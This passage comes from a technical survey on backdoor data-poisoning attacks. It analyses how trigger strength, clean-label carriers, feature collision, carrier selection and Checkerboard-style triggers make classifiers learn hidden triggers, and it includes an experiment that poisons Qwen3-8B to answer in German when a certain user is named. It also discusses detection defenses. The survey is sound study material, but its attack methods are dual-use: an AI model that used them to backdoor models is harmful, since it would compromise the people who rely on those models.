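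An experiment on the same two classes tested the predictions. It brightened a 2 × 2 patch in the top-left corner of some airplanes, relabelled those images as automobiles and varied the patch's training strength from 0 to 1.5. The test strength stayed at 0.5, which brightens each of the patch's twelve color values by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. In logistic regression, clean accuracy rose with training strength, while attack success peaked and then declined. Artificial Gaussian data with the same means and covariance gave closely matching curves. A ResNet-18, a deep network that the theorems do not cover, showed the same pattern over 25 runs. The agreement for the deep network is only qualitative, and it comes from a two-class problem much simpler than most image classification.

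### Training strength and test strength

These results seem to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that larger triggers work better. But Wang and colleagues use the same trigger in training and at test time, so both grow together, whereas Flynn and colleagues vary only the training trigger.

The formulas reproduce both findings. If the two strengths are equal, the trigger raises the score by αh_v = Aα² / (B + Cα²), which always increases with α toward A/C. The imprint weakens beyond the peak, but the longer test trigger more than compensates. The table continues the worked example, with a variance of 1 in every direction, class centers one unit from the origin and enough data to make the noise term negligible.

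| Training strength | 1 | 4.5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imprint h_v | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Success, test strength fixed at 5 | 41% | 76% | 61% | 39% |
| Success, test strength equal to training strength | 20% | 71% | 94% | 97% |

Seddik and Seddik also use the same strength for both stages. They prove that, for a linear classifier, success rises with strength toward a ceiling below 100 percent. When the class centers are one standard deviation from the origin, this ceiling approaches Φ(2), or 97.7 percent, as the number of poisoned examples becomes very small. The bottom row of the table levels off at about 98 percent.

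A fixed test trigger is the more realistic assumption when something physical limits the trigger, such as how large a sticker on a stop sign can be without attracting attention. Other attackers can train with a faint trigger and use a stronger one at test time, as Turner and colleagues suggested. In the worked example, a test trigger of strength 20 succeeds 98 percent of the time if the training trigger had strength 1, and 97 percent if it had strength 20.

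### A single poisoned example

Peinemann and colleagues reduce the number of poisoned examples to one. Their proof for linear classifiers uses the hinge loss, which is zero for an example that scores at least 1 on the correct side of the boundary and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. The victim minimizes half the squared length of θ plus c times the total hinge loss. At the minimum, θ is c times the sum of the examples that still fall short, each multiplied by its label.

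Suppose the poisoned example, a vector x_p of length r, were one of those that fell short. It would then contribute c r² to its own score. Each of the n clean examples has a length of at most R. If none has a cosine larger than q with x_p, together they can subtract at most c n q R r. Once r² − n q R r exceeds 1/c, the poisoned example's score must be above 1, which contradicts the assumption that it fell short. Solving for r gives the condition in the theorem:

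r > ½ ( nqR + √(n²q²R² + 4/c) ).

At test time the attacker adds B times x_p to an input, where B is a known limit on the absolute value of the classifier's scores. The input's original score is at least −B and the addition raises it by at least B, so the new score cannot be negative and the classifier predicts the target class.

The attacker needs the values of R, n, c and B but no clean examples, because a random direction usually keeps q small. However, for 1,000 clean examples with 784 values each, and with R and c both equal to 1, the guarantee gives a 99 percent chance of success only if the poisoned example is about 160 times as long as the longest clean one. The required length is this large because the bound allows for all 1,000 clean examples counteracting the poison as strongly as possible, which does not happen with real examples.

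For linear regression, the attacker also needs to query the trained model, because the trigger has to produce an exact number, not just a positive score. The theorem for ReLU networks further requires that the network have no constant terms, that its layers be very wide, and that training move its weights only a limited distance from their random starting values. The attacker must also know how steeply the output can change around the poisoned example. Without constant terms, doubling an input doubles the output, so a large enough multiple of x_p outweighs any clean input the attacker adds it to.

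Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on seven data sets, including handwritten digits, photographs, spam and records of forest cover. In classification, it succeeded on every triggered input and reduced clean accuracy only modestly, if at all. On the spam data and on CIFAR-10, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean one. But the test trigger for CIFAR-10 was about four times that length, too long for any valid set of pixel values, and the poisoned image was pure random noise. Peinemann and colleagues leave open how to evade outlier filters.

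### From a tilted boundary to a curved one

A flat boundary can respond to the poison only by tilting as a whole. Seddik and Seddik add a quadratic unit to their linear classifier so that the boundary can curve. The unit squares how far an input lies along some direction u, so it responds strongly to inputs with a large trigger and hardly at all to the rest.

A weaker trigger can backdoor a model that learns its own features because the trigger's effect grows faster with its strength, α. In the linear classifier, the weight along the trigger is at first proportional to πα, where π is the poisoned fraction of the attacked class. The test trigger multiplies that weight by α, so the total effect is of order πα². In the feature-learning model, the weight on the squared feature is at first proportional to πα², and the test trigger multiplies it by α², for a total of order πα⁴. To keep the effect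 constant as π shrinks, α must grow as π^(−1/2) in the linear classifier but only as π^(−1/4) in the feature-learning model. The ceiling on the success rate is the same for both.

The calculation assumes that u already points in the best direction for detecting the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained all the parameters by gradient descent, the learned direction reached 60 to 95 percent of the maximum possible alignment. They also compared ordinary networks with frozen features to ones with adaptable features, on synthetic data and three image data sets. The networks with adaptable features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate.

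### The region around triggered inputs

In a deep network the boundary can bend in many places, and where it bends most easily depends on where the clean examples are. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) describes experiments that relabelled points in the sparse margin between classes. Relabelling five to ten points was enough to give a better than 95 percent chance that the network would assign the whole margin to the target class, with little effect on the dense interiors of the classes. This fits the density argument from the two-class plane.

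*Backdoor Smoothing* (Grosse, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found that random noise often changed a classifier's predictions for clean images but rarely for images with a working trigger. The paper added noise to an image 250 times and calculated the entropy of the predicted classes, which is zero if the prediction never changes and high if it jumps between many classes. The result is surprising because a triggered stop sign is still almost entirely a stop sign, so one might expect it to sit in a narrow pocket of "speed limit" territory surrounded by correctly classified signs, where a small disturbance would restore the right answer.

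Backdoors tended to succeed more often in networks whose predictions were smoother around triggered images. The correlation between the entropy around these images and the trigger's success was −0.77 across backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and −0.58 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Some of this correlation is expected, because a trigger that moves only half of all images across the boundary will leave many of them close to it, where noise easily changes the prediction.

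*MDTD* (Rajabi, Niu and colleagues, 2023) measured the distance to the boundary more directly by estimating the certified radius, which is the radius of the largest ball around an image within which the model's prediction stays the same. The table gives averages over 200 clean and 200 triggered images.

| Data set | Clean images | *BadNets* patch | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.875 | 0.308 |
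| CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.657 | 0.103 |
| German traffic signs | 0.308 | 0.663 | 0.749 |

Several other triggers gave an average radius of 0.893 with almost no variation, which suggests the method could not return anything larger. The one exception to the pattern was L2 inv, which gave a radius of 0.239 on the traffic signs, smaller than the clean average.

Removing the trigger returns a triggered image to its original class, so some part of the decision boundary lies within one trigger length of the image. Only someone who knows the trigger has this short way to cross the boundary. Random noise almost never removes the trigger, and in the directions that noise usually takes, the triggered image is deep inside the target class's region.

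An image can have a smooth neighborhood even when the network was not poisoned. Grosse and colleagues also used Neural Cleanse, a defense that searches a trained model for a small pattern that sends every image to one class. They found such patterns even in networks trained without poison, and images carrying them had neighborhoods as smooth as those of images with real triggers. Universal perturbations, which cause errors on many images without sending them all to one class, did not produce the effect. The smoothness may therefore come from any pattern strong enough to override the rest of the image, whether or not an attacker trained the network to respond to it.

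Backdoors also change the boundary around images without a trigger. In *Model X-ray*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took the plane through three clean images, extended it well beyond them and recorded the network's prediction at 10,000 points on a grid. In an unpoisoned network, the classes of the three images usually cover much of the plane. In a backdoored network, those areas tend to shrink, and the target class surrounds them. The target class took up as much as 80 to 90 percent of the area, averaged over 20 such planes.

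Much of each plane consists of points with pixel values far outside the normal range, which no camera could produce. No clean training examples lie there to counteract the poison, and an extreme value in the corner of such an "image" might activate a patch detector by itself. The large areas therefore do not mean that the backdoor controls how most realistic images are classified, and the networks' clean accuracy shows that it does not.

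The effect is still regular enough to identify backdoored networks. For each of four combinations of data set and architecture, Su and colleagues trained 20 clean networks and 20 with each of seven attacks. They scored every network by the share of the planes that it assigned to the clean images' own classes. For the *BadNets* patch, a backdoored network had a smaller share than a clean one in at least 99.8 percent of pairs. In the least detectable case, an attack that slightly reduces the number of colors in CIFAR-10 images, the figure was about 75 percent. The effect weakened at lower poisoning rates, and WaNet, which warps images, enlarged the clean areas instead.

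The three sets of measurements come from increasingly modern networks. Grosse and colleagues used only small networks and a ResNet-18. Rajabi and colleagues extended the comparison of triggered and clean inputs to five image data sets, and also applied their detection method to audio and graph data. *Model X-ray* includes a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, but it measured areas around clean images and did not repeat the noise test.

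### The trigger as a shortcut

Su and colleagues attribute the enlarged target region to a shortcut. A trigger that always appears with the same label is a much simpler cue than the shape of a bird or a truck, and a network that detects it can ignore the rest of the image. This would also explain the smooth surroundings, because noise elsewhere in the image no longer matters.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) builds a defense on this preference for simple clues. It adds to the network a shallow branch that has enough capacity to learn a trigger but too little to learn complex shapes. Before training, the shallow branch and the main network receive gradients of about the same size on both poisoned and clean examples. The shallow branch then fits the poisoned examples faster and takes over most of their error signal, so the main network learns less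 of the backdoor.

A network learns a trigger, however simple, only if the trigger helps to predict the labels. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Homeopathic Learning*. They added a white corner patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The training set also held correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, but no clean images of 0 to 4. After training, the network classified patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as "7" only 9.8 percent of the time. When they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training set, the figure rose to 60.5 percent. Without the patch, the network almost never classified the test images as "7".

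In the smaller training set, the network could fit the poisoned images by labelling every 0 to 4 as a 7, with or without a patch. The clean images ruled that out, so only the patch separated the digits labelled "7" from the rest. The correctly labelled stop signs served the same purpose in the *BadNets* experiment.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a linear method that prefers small weights. Suppose a model has one feature for the task and one for the trigger, with the task feature three times as large. Every poisoned example contains both features, so the model fits these examples as long as the two contributions add up to 1. With the smallest weights that do this, the task contributes 0.9 and the trigger 0.1. If the training data also includes clean examples of the same task, the task's contribution must be zero to fit them, so the trigger has to contribute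 the whole 1.

They found the same behavior in recent language models. They instructed Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing any German, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the instruction, the copy answered in German for 72 percent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, and training on twenty times as many led the model to answer in German at most 4 percent of the time.

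Clean data are not always necessary. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, reached 74 percent in one run when trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists. Clean data made up of unrelated instructions weakened the effect, which was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in everything but the trigger and the German source.

Clean examples can therefore weaken a backdoor by competing with the poison where the triggered inputs land, as in the two-class plane. They can also strengthen it if they resemble the carriers but lack the trigger, because they leave the trigger as the only feature that explains the attacker's label. The poisoning rate does not distinguish between these cases. A defender who trains a model only on a batch of suspicious examples may find no backdoor, even though the same examples would create one as part of the full training set.

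## Correct labels make a trigger harder to learn

In the clean-label version of the road-sign attack, speed-limit signs with and without a yellow square have the same correct label, so a network can fit all of them by recognizing speed-limit signs and ignoring the square. The position of the poisoned images also makes the trigger harder to learn, because they lie among speed-limit signs, while the inputs the attacker wants to change are stop signs.

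### The distance that correct labels add

The two-class plane of Wang and colleagues shows how much this distance hinders the attacker. The target class is centered at (3, 0) and the other class at (−3, 0), with variances of 3 horizontally and 1/2 vertically. Suppose the attacker adds an upward trigger of length s to 40 percent of the target class and leaves every label unchanged. The poisoned examples then make up 20 percent of the training set, as in the calculation with false labels.

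At test time, a triggered input from the center of the other class lands at (−3, s). Measured against the peak density of a full class, the examples there come in these amounts:

- clean examples of the other class: e^(−s²)
- poisoned examples: 0.4 e^(−6)
- clean examples of the target class: 0.6 e^(−6) e^(−s²), which is small enough to ignore

The factor e^(−6) comes from the correct labels. The poisoned cloud is centered at (3, s), six units to the right of the test input, and over that distance its density falls to e^(−36/6) of its peak. The prediction flips when

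0.4 e^(−6) > e^(−s²), or s² > 6 + ln 2.5 ≈ 6.92,

so the trigger has to be longer than 2.63. With false labels, 1.18 was enough.

Now suppose the attacker first shifts the carriers three units to the left, to the midpoint between the classes, and then adds the trigger. The gap is half as wide, so the 6 in the condition shrinks to 9/6, or 1.5, and a trigger longer than 1.55 suffices. In general, if a horizontal distance d separates the center of the poisoned cloud from the test input, and the attacker poisons a share q of the target class, the condition is approximately

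s² > d²/6 + ln(1/q).

The right-hand side depends on the square of the distance but only on the logarithm of the amount of poison. Moving the carriers to the midpoint lowers it by 4.5. To get the same reduction by adding poison, the attacker would have to poison e^4.5, or about 90, times as many examples.

The last column of the table gives the share of triggered inputs from the other class that the best possible classifier assigns to the target class when the trigger has length 3.

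| Carriers | Length that flips the other class's center | Success at length 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, not moved | 2.63 | 65% |
| Correct labels, moved to the midpoint | 1.55 | 92% |
| Correct labels, moved to the other class's center | 0.96 | 97% |
| False labels, from both classes | 1.18 | 97% |

The trigger required in the third row is shorter than in the fourth because half the poison in the false-label example came from the target class and was too far away to help much.

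The analysis above assumes an ideal predictor, which knows the density of each group even where the training set contains no examples. Only about one in 3,800 of the unmoved poisoned examples would lie as far left as the other class's center. An ordinary training set would have none there, so the prediction would depend on how the model extrapolates. In a linear classifier, the trigger adds the same amount to the score of every input, however far that input is from the training examples. Deep networks can also respond to a shared feature in inputs unlike the ones they learned it from. *Checkerboard* achieved a 96 percent success rate on images from the other classes by adding a faint pattern to 20 otherwise unaltered target-class images. The plane therefore helps explain what makes a clean-label attack easier, but it is a poor guide to how many images the attacker needs.

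### Why easy carriers have little effect

Extrapolation helps the attacker only if the network gives the trigger some weight. With the standard classification loss, a training example pushes up the score of its own label in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that label. This factor is 0.01 for a carrier that the network recognizes with 99 percent confidence, 0.5 for one on the boundary between two classes, and close to 1 for one that is badly misclassified.

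Once a network has learned what birds look like, training on a clear, correctly labeled picture of a bird with a trigger in the corner hardly changes the network's weights. Examples near the decision boundary affect training more than examples deep inside a class, and examples on the wrong side of the boundary affect it most. The ordering is the same in the plane, where the required trigger keeps getting shorter as the carriers cross the midpoint and approach the other class.

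### Making carriers hard to classify

Turner and colleagues designed their 2019 attack around this idea. They used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes, and their trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel black-and-white pattern in one corner. For each target class, they poisoned 20, 75, 300, 1,250 or all 5,000 images. About 75 poisoned images had been enough with false labels. When the labels were correct and the trigger was the only change to the images, the attack was ineffective below 300 images, and even with 1,250 the success rate exceeded 50 percent for only one of the ten target classes.

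They then altered the carriers before adding the trigger, in one of two ways. One was an adversarial perturbation, computed on a separate network because the attacker has no access to the victim's. It replaces an image x, whose label is y, with

x_adv = the x′ that maximizes L(x′, y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the separate network's loss. Turner and colleagues set ε to 300 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 color values, that allows a change of about 5 in each. The other way used a generative model, a network that turns a short vector into an image. They looked for the vectors that best reproduced the carrier and an image from another class, moved a fifth of the way from the first vector to the second, and generated a new image from the result.

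With 75 perturbed images, the attack's success rate passed 50 percent for half of the classes. Clean accuracy did not visibly drop unless the attacker poisoned the whole target class, in which case the network relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified clean images of that class.

Turner and colleagues also tracked the loss on the poisoned images during training. It was low when the images carried the trigger and stayed high when they did not, which is good evidence that the network had learned to classify these images only by the trigger.

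Interpolation worked less well than perturbation, although it also makes images harder to classify. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry offer an explanation in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier version of the same work. At test time, the trigger has to override a clear image from another class. Interpolated images are blurry and contain few strong features of any class, so a network can fit them with a weak response to the trigger. Perturbed images contain features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn a response strong enough to override those features to fit them.

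A test with random noise supports this. Adding a little noise to the carriers generally made the attack more effective, but adding a lot made it fail, even though very noisy images are even harder to recognize. Making carriers hard to recognize is therefore not enough. In terms of the plane, heavy noise moves carriers away from the target class without bringing them closer to the inputs that the attacker wants to change.

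Making the perturbations two and four times as large raised the attack's success rate, but the images began to look wrong for their labels. Turner and colleagues chose their limits so that every image they inspected still matched its label. They judged this themselves and did not test it on other people. If an attacker keeps making a bird look more like a frog, the image eventually becomes a frog labelled "bird", which is dirty-label poisoning.

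### Later tests of the method

Later researchers have had much less success with this attack. *COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports a success rate of 66 percent with 2,500 poisoned images, half of the target class, and 0.8 percent with 25. *Checkerboard* reports 23 percent with 500 images and the attack's published settings, and less than 1 percent with 20 images and a limit of 10 out of 255 on the change to any pixel value.

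Data augmentation may explain part of the gap. Most training procedures randomly crop and flip the images, but Turner and colleagues left these steps out of their basic tests. When they added them, a trigger in a single corner became almost useless. A trigger repeated in all four corners, which survives both operations, worked better than it had without augmentation, perhaps because the varied images were harder to learn and the network relied on the trigger more. A much fainter trigger failed with 75 images but still worked with 300 or more. Whenever it succeeded at least 20 percent of the time, using the full-strength pattern at test time raised the rate to nearly 100 percent.

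### Feature collision

Turner and colleagues' perturbations move an image away from its own class without aiming at any particular point. An attacker who knows the network's feature extractor can aim. In Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, the attacker starts with a target-class image t and an image s̃ from another class that carries the trigger, and looks for an image z that solves

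minimize ‖φ(z) − φ(s̃)‖², subject to no pixel value of z differing from t by more than 16 out of 255,

where φ is the feature extractor. To a person, z looks like t, so its label is correct. Its learned representation is close to that of a triggered image from the other class. This is the trick behind the dog whose representation nearly matched a fish's, extended from one particular fish to any image that carries the trigger. To make it general, Saha and colleagues optimized many poisoned images together against a changing sample of triggered ones, with the trigger in random positions.

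In representation space, such a carrier has moved all the way to the triggered inputs, as in the third row of the table for the plane. If this geometric account is right, feature collision should work about as well as false labels, and it did in an experiment by Saha and colleagues. They took ten random pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and retrained the last layer of an existing network to distinguish the two classes in each pair, using 800 clean images of the target class. The trigger covered less than 2 percent of each image. The table gives the share of triggered images that the network assigned to the target class.

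| Poisoned images | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, visible trigger | 45% | 58% | 73% | 78% |
| Correct labels, feature collision | 40% | 56% | 70% | 79% |

They also plotted the representations along the line perpendicular to the decision boundary. A clean classifier placed most of the triggered images on the correct side. Training on the poison shifted the boundary, and many of the same images were then on the target side.

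The trigger is a patch of bright colors that anyone would see at test time, but it never appears in the training set, so inspecting every training image would not reveal it.

The attack depends on the victim keeping the feature extractor that the attacker used. Saha and colleagues repeated it with representations from an earlier layer. It succeeded about 50 percent of the time when the victim retrained only the last layer, and 35 percent when the victim retrained the last three from scratch. The attack also works best against one chosen source class, because a small set of poisoned images can't be close in feature space to triggered images from every class. With 20 classes, the trigger made the model classify 69 percent of images from a chosen class as the target, but only 31 percent when the images could come from any class.

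### Carriers that are hard to begin with

An attacker doesn't need to alter carriers if the target class already contains images that are hard for networks to classify. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) argue that false labels work so well because mislabelled carriers have features unlike those of the target class, so the network can't fit them with anything it has learned about that class. They then looked for correctly labelled images with the same property. When they put a pattern of faint stripes on a tenth of a CIFAR-10 class, the attack's success rate rose steadily as they chose harder images.

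An attacker who supplies the data for one class and knows nothing about the others cannot train a copy of the victim's model to find the difficult images. Instead, the attacker can run the images through a publicly available network and pick those whose representations are farthest from their 50 nearest neighbors in the class. With a plain patch on 10 percent of the class, this selection raised the attack's success rate from 45 to 92 percent. On German traffic signs, it raised the rate only from 6 to 11 percent.

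The 45 percent for randomly chosen carriers is surprisingly high, since Huynh and colleagues got 5 percent with a plain patch after poisoning five times as large a share of a CIFAR-10 class. Whether an ordinary patch fails with correct labels evidently depends a great deal on the patch and the training procedure.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, measure difficulty by how often a network that had classified an image correctly gets it wrong again later in training. They also prefer images that the network confuses with many different classes. Poisoning 1 percent of CIFAR-10, which is a tenth of the target class, they compared these selection rules with random choice:

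| Trigger | Random carriers | Often forgotten | Often forgotten, varied mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 37% | 72% | 82% |
| Blended pattern | 53% | 71% | 85% |
| Slight reduction in colors | 1% | 78% | 84% |

The last column shows the best of four ways of combining the two criteria, so it slightly overstates how well combining them works. The gain from varied mistakes fits the geometry, because the attacker wants to change inputs from nine other classes, and carriers that resemble several of those classes are close to more of these inputs than carriers that all resemble cats. The most striking result is in the bottom row, where a faint trigger that had no effect on random carriers succeeded more than 80% of the time on well-chosen ones.

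Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, compared carriers near the boundary with carriers far beyond it. They trained a model on film reviews and online comments, then used its predictions to choose which target-class texts to poison. Over 48 combinations of model, data set and trigger, the average success rate was 68 percent for the texts given the lowest probability of being in their own class, 55 percent for those the model barely classified correctly, 53 percent for those it barely misclassified, and 42 percent for a random selection.

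That ordering agrees with the argument from the loss, but the averages are less reliable than they look because they include some models that failed to train. One model, with random carriers, classified only 49.9 percent of clean reviews correctly in a two-class problem, and its success rate of zero still counts toward the average. Among BERT models (a standard type of language model) trained on long film reviews, where clean accuracy was normal throughout, the just-wrong carriers did as well as the most-wrong ones, at 89 and 88 percent. On single sentences from reviews, the just-right carriers did best. Hard carriers usually beat random ones, but how far beyond the boundary they should be is not settled. A text that a good model confidently places in another class may also be mislabeled, and a careful inspector could remove it for that reason.

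The same pattern appears in malware detection, where the target class is "harmless". According to *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026), earlier research found that harmless files resembling malware make better carriers than other harmless files.

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* quantifies this idea as the average confidence with which a clean model still recognizes target-class images after the attacker has added the trigger. Lower confidence gives a tighter upper bound on the attacker's error. The paper uses this relationship to explain why existing attacks do worse when the carriers are synthetic images from a generative model, since clean models remain more confident about those images than about real photographs when both carry the trigger. The bound doesn't prove that confidence is the cause, but it is consistent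 with the experiments on hard carriers. Because confidence is measured with the trigger in place, an attacker can lower it by changing either the carrier or the trigger.

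## Fixed patterns and boundary-crossing triggers compared

An attacker who leaves the carriers as they are still has to choose a trigger. The attack depends entirely on the poison if the trigger has no effect on an ordinary network, and less so if the trigger already pushes ordinary networks toward the wrong answer. The resulting attacks differ considerably, even when the triggered images look alike.

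### Testing a trigger on a clean model

A fixed-pattern trigger, such as the yellow square on the stop signs, is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every input and chooses without regard to any model's decision boundary. An attacker chooses a boundary-crossing trigger because it already pushes inputs toward or across the decision boundary of a clean model (one trained without poison).

Outsiders rarely know why an attacker chose a trigger, but they can measure how often the same trigger succeeds on a clean model. If this clean-model success rate is no higher than the rate at which the clean model mistakes unaltered inputs for the target class, training on the poison has to create the whole region into which the trigger moves inputs. If it is nearly as high as the success rate on the poisoned model, the attacker is exploiting a weakness that existed without the poison.

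In a linear classifier, the two kinds of trigger differ in their dot product with the weight vector θ. The model predicts the target class when the score θ · x + b is positive, so an input from another class with a score of −m lies m/‖θ‖ from the boundary. Adding a trigger δ changes the score by θ · δ, and the input crosses if θ · δ > m. A trigger that points along θ succeeds once it is longer than m/‖θ‖. A trigger at right angles to θ leaves the score unchanged at any length, so it can work only if retraining changes θ.

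In the two-class plane of Wang and colleagues, θ points from the center of the other class to the center of the target class. If the clouds were tilted, θ would tilt away from that line. The table shows how triggers of length 3 in various directions affect inputs from the other class. The clean model's decision boundary is the vertical line at zero. The poisoned model is the best possible classifier after the attacker adds the trigger to 40 percent of the target class without changing the labels.

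| Direction of the trigger | Success on the clean model | Success on the poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Straight up | 4% | 65% |
| Diagonally up and toward the target class | 31% | 43% |
| Straight toward the target class | 50% | 44% |

About 4 percent of the other class is on the wrong side of the boundary without any trigger, so the upward trigger has no effect on the clean model and succeeds only because of the poison. The trigger that points toward the target class succeeds half the time without poison, and poisoning makes it slightly less effective. Poisoning moves 40 percent of the target class farther from the boundary, which leaves fewer target examples near it, and the boundary then shifts a quarter of a unit toward the target class.

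The diagonal trigger succeeds partly because of the existing boundary and partly because of the poison, and the same is probably true of many real triggers. The clean-model success rate is therefore better treated as a scale than as a yes-or-no test.

The rate also leaves out some of a trigger's effects, because it counts only inputs that cross the boundary into the target class. A trigger that moved every input nine tenths of the way to the boundary could have a rate close to zero. A trigger that made the model classify every image as "frog" would score zero if the attacker had chosen "bird" as the target.

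### Changing the trigger is not changing the carriers

The attacks of Turner and colleagues and of Saha and colleagues combine altered carriers with a fixed-pattern trigger, and only the trigger is added to test inputs. By contrast, a boundary-crossing trigger itself pushes test inputs across the decision boundary.

When the labels are correct, a boundary-crossing trigger has a disadvantage, because the attacker adds it to target-class images and it pushes them deeper into their own class. In the plane, a clean model gives an example at (3, 0) about a 0.25 percent probability of not belonging to the target class, and moving the example three units to the right divides that probability by about 400. The network then learns very little from the example, as with any carrier that is easy to classify.

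The same conflict appears in a bound on the attacker's error, which *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* takes from a theorem by Yu and colleagues. The bound is tighter when a clean model has low confidence in triggered target-class images, but a trigger that pushes everything toward the target class tends to raise that confidence. The theorem also requires the trigger to depend little on the image's class, which is always true when every image gets the same pattern. Finally, poisoning must change the model's response to the trigger alone by about as much as it changes the response to an image carrying the trigger.

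The paper's own trigger is hard to classify as either type. The attacker optimizes it to make a clean model assign images to the target class, so adding it to target-class images should make them easier to recognize. Yet a clean model's average confidence in triggered target-class images was only 0.38 on one data set and 0.23 on another. The trigger evidently does not move images firmly into the target class, perhaps because the attacker applies it inside an image generator that then redraws the picture.

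### Checkerboard as a theory of what networks learn

SIG, which Barni, Kallas and Tondi introduced in 2019, is a simple fixed-pattern attack with correct labels. It adds a sinusoidal signal to target-class images, which appears as soft stripes of varying brightness. The attacker needs no model to make the pattern, but nothing in the method shows that stripes are a good choice.

*Checkerboard* tries to derive the best fixed pattern from the statistics of photographs. Suppose someone wants to tell triggered images from clean ones by a single weighted sum of pixel values, with weights w. The Fisher ratio measures how well this can work. It is the squared difference between the two groups' average sums, divided by the total of their variances. Adding αδ to every image shifts the average image by αδ and leaves the covariance Σ unchanged, so the ratio is

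α² (wᵀδ)² / (2 wᵀΣw).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, and with those weights the ratio becomes

(α²/2) δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ.

Apart from the factor of one half, this is the trigger's squared length in standard deviations, which also determined the thresholds in the two-class plane. But *Checkerboard* limits the change in each pixel value to at most α, rather than limiting the trigger's total length, so every entry of δ lies between −1 and 1.

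The attacker does not know Σ⁻¹ and has no images from which to estimate it. *Checkerboard* therefore replaces it with an assumption about photographs in general, that neighboring pixels tend to have similar brightness. It also requires the pattern to be the same in red, green and blue, so that it alters brightness and not color. If g_i is the pattern's value at pixel i, the quantity to maximize is then

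λ Σ (g_i − g_j)² + β Σ g_i².

The first sum covers all pairs of horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels, and λ and β are positive constants. A pattern whose neighboring pixels differ sharply scores high, while a gradual brightening from left to right scores low because photographs contain many such gradients.

Each squared difference is at most 4, and each g_i² is at most 1. A checkerboard of single pixels alternating between 1 and −1 reaches both limits everywhere, because each pixel has the opposite sign to its horizontal and vertical neighbors. Only this pattern and its negative do so, whatever the values of λ and β. A sine wave of the same amplitude that repeats every eight pixels scores about 27 times lower on the first sum, which may partly explain why SIG needs a stronger signal.

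The result depends on which pixels count as neighbors. Diagonal neighbors on a checkerboard have the same sign. If the assumption also covered them, with slightly more than half the weight of horizontal and vertical neighbors, one-pixel stripes would score higher than the checkerboard.

### How well the theory predicts learning

A pattern can be easy to separate from clean images without a network learning to associate it with a label. *Checkerboard* treats these as separate problems and relies on experiments to answer the second. One test compared several patterns on CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 photographs), using 20 poisoned images for each pattern and changing each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255. The patterns in the table use only the values 1 and −1, so their scores depend only on how many of the 1,984 pairs of adjacent pixels have opposite signs.

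| Pattern | Adjacent pairs with opposite signs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 1,984 | 96% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 992 | 84% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 992 | 58% |
| Checkerboard of 2 × 2 blocks | 960 | 34% |
| Random light and dark pixels | about 992 | 4% |

The pattern with the highest score also worked best, as the theory predicts. But random pixels were almost useless, despite scoring about as high as stripes. Stripes presumably worked better because they are regular. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so it can detect a repeating pattern anywhere in the image. Random cropping during training also shifts the image by a few pixels, which hardly changes stripes but moves every random pixel out of place.

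Another comparison is stronger evidence against the idea that separability alone makes a trigger learnable. *Checkerboard* also used the covariance of all 50,000 training images to search for the pattern with the highest Fisher ratio. The attack's success rate was 10 percent when the pattern could vary by color and 93 percent when the search allowed only brightness patterns. Allowing color can only raise the highest achievable ratio, so the much less effective color pattern was probably the more separable one, although the search guaranteed only local optima. The restriction to brightness therefore contributes at least as much to the attack as the Fisher ratio does.

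With 20 poisoned images, only 0.4 percent of the target class, the attack had a success rate of 95.72 percent on a ResNet-18, and a single poisoned image gave 74 percent. On clean models, the same pattern succeeded 5.20 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and less than 0.1 percent of the time on the other three data sets, so the trigger is a fixed pattern by the test as well as by design. If a clean CIFAR-10 network's ordinary errors were spread evenly, they would put only about 0.7 percent of other images in a given class, so the pattern apparently pushes a few images toward the target class used in the test.

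ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, was harder to attack. The attack used 520 poisoned images and a limit of 16 out of 255 to reach a success rate of 83.76 percent. The poisoned images made up 0.4 percent of the training set but 40 percent of the target class. With 460, the success rate fell to 59 percent. If neighboring pixels were equally similar in both data sets, the larger images and stronger pattern would make the Fisher ratio more than a hundred times higher than on CIFAR-10. Something besides the ratio must make the pattern harder to learn, and *Checkerboard* points to the richer texture of the images.

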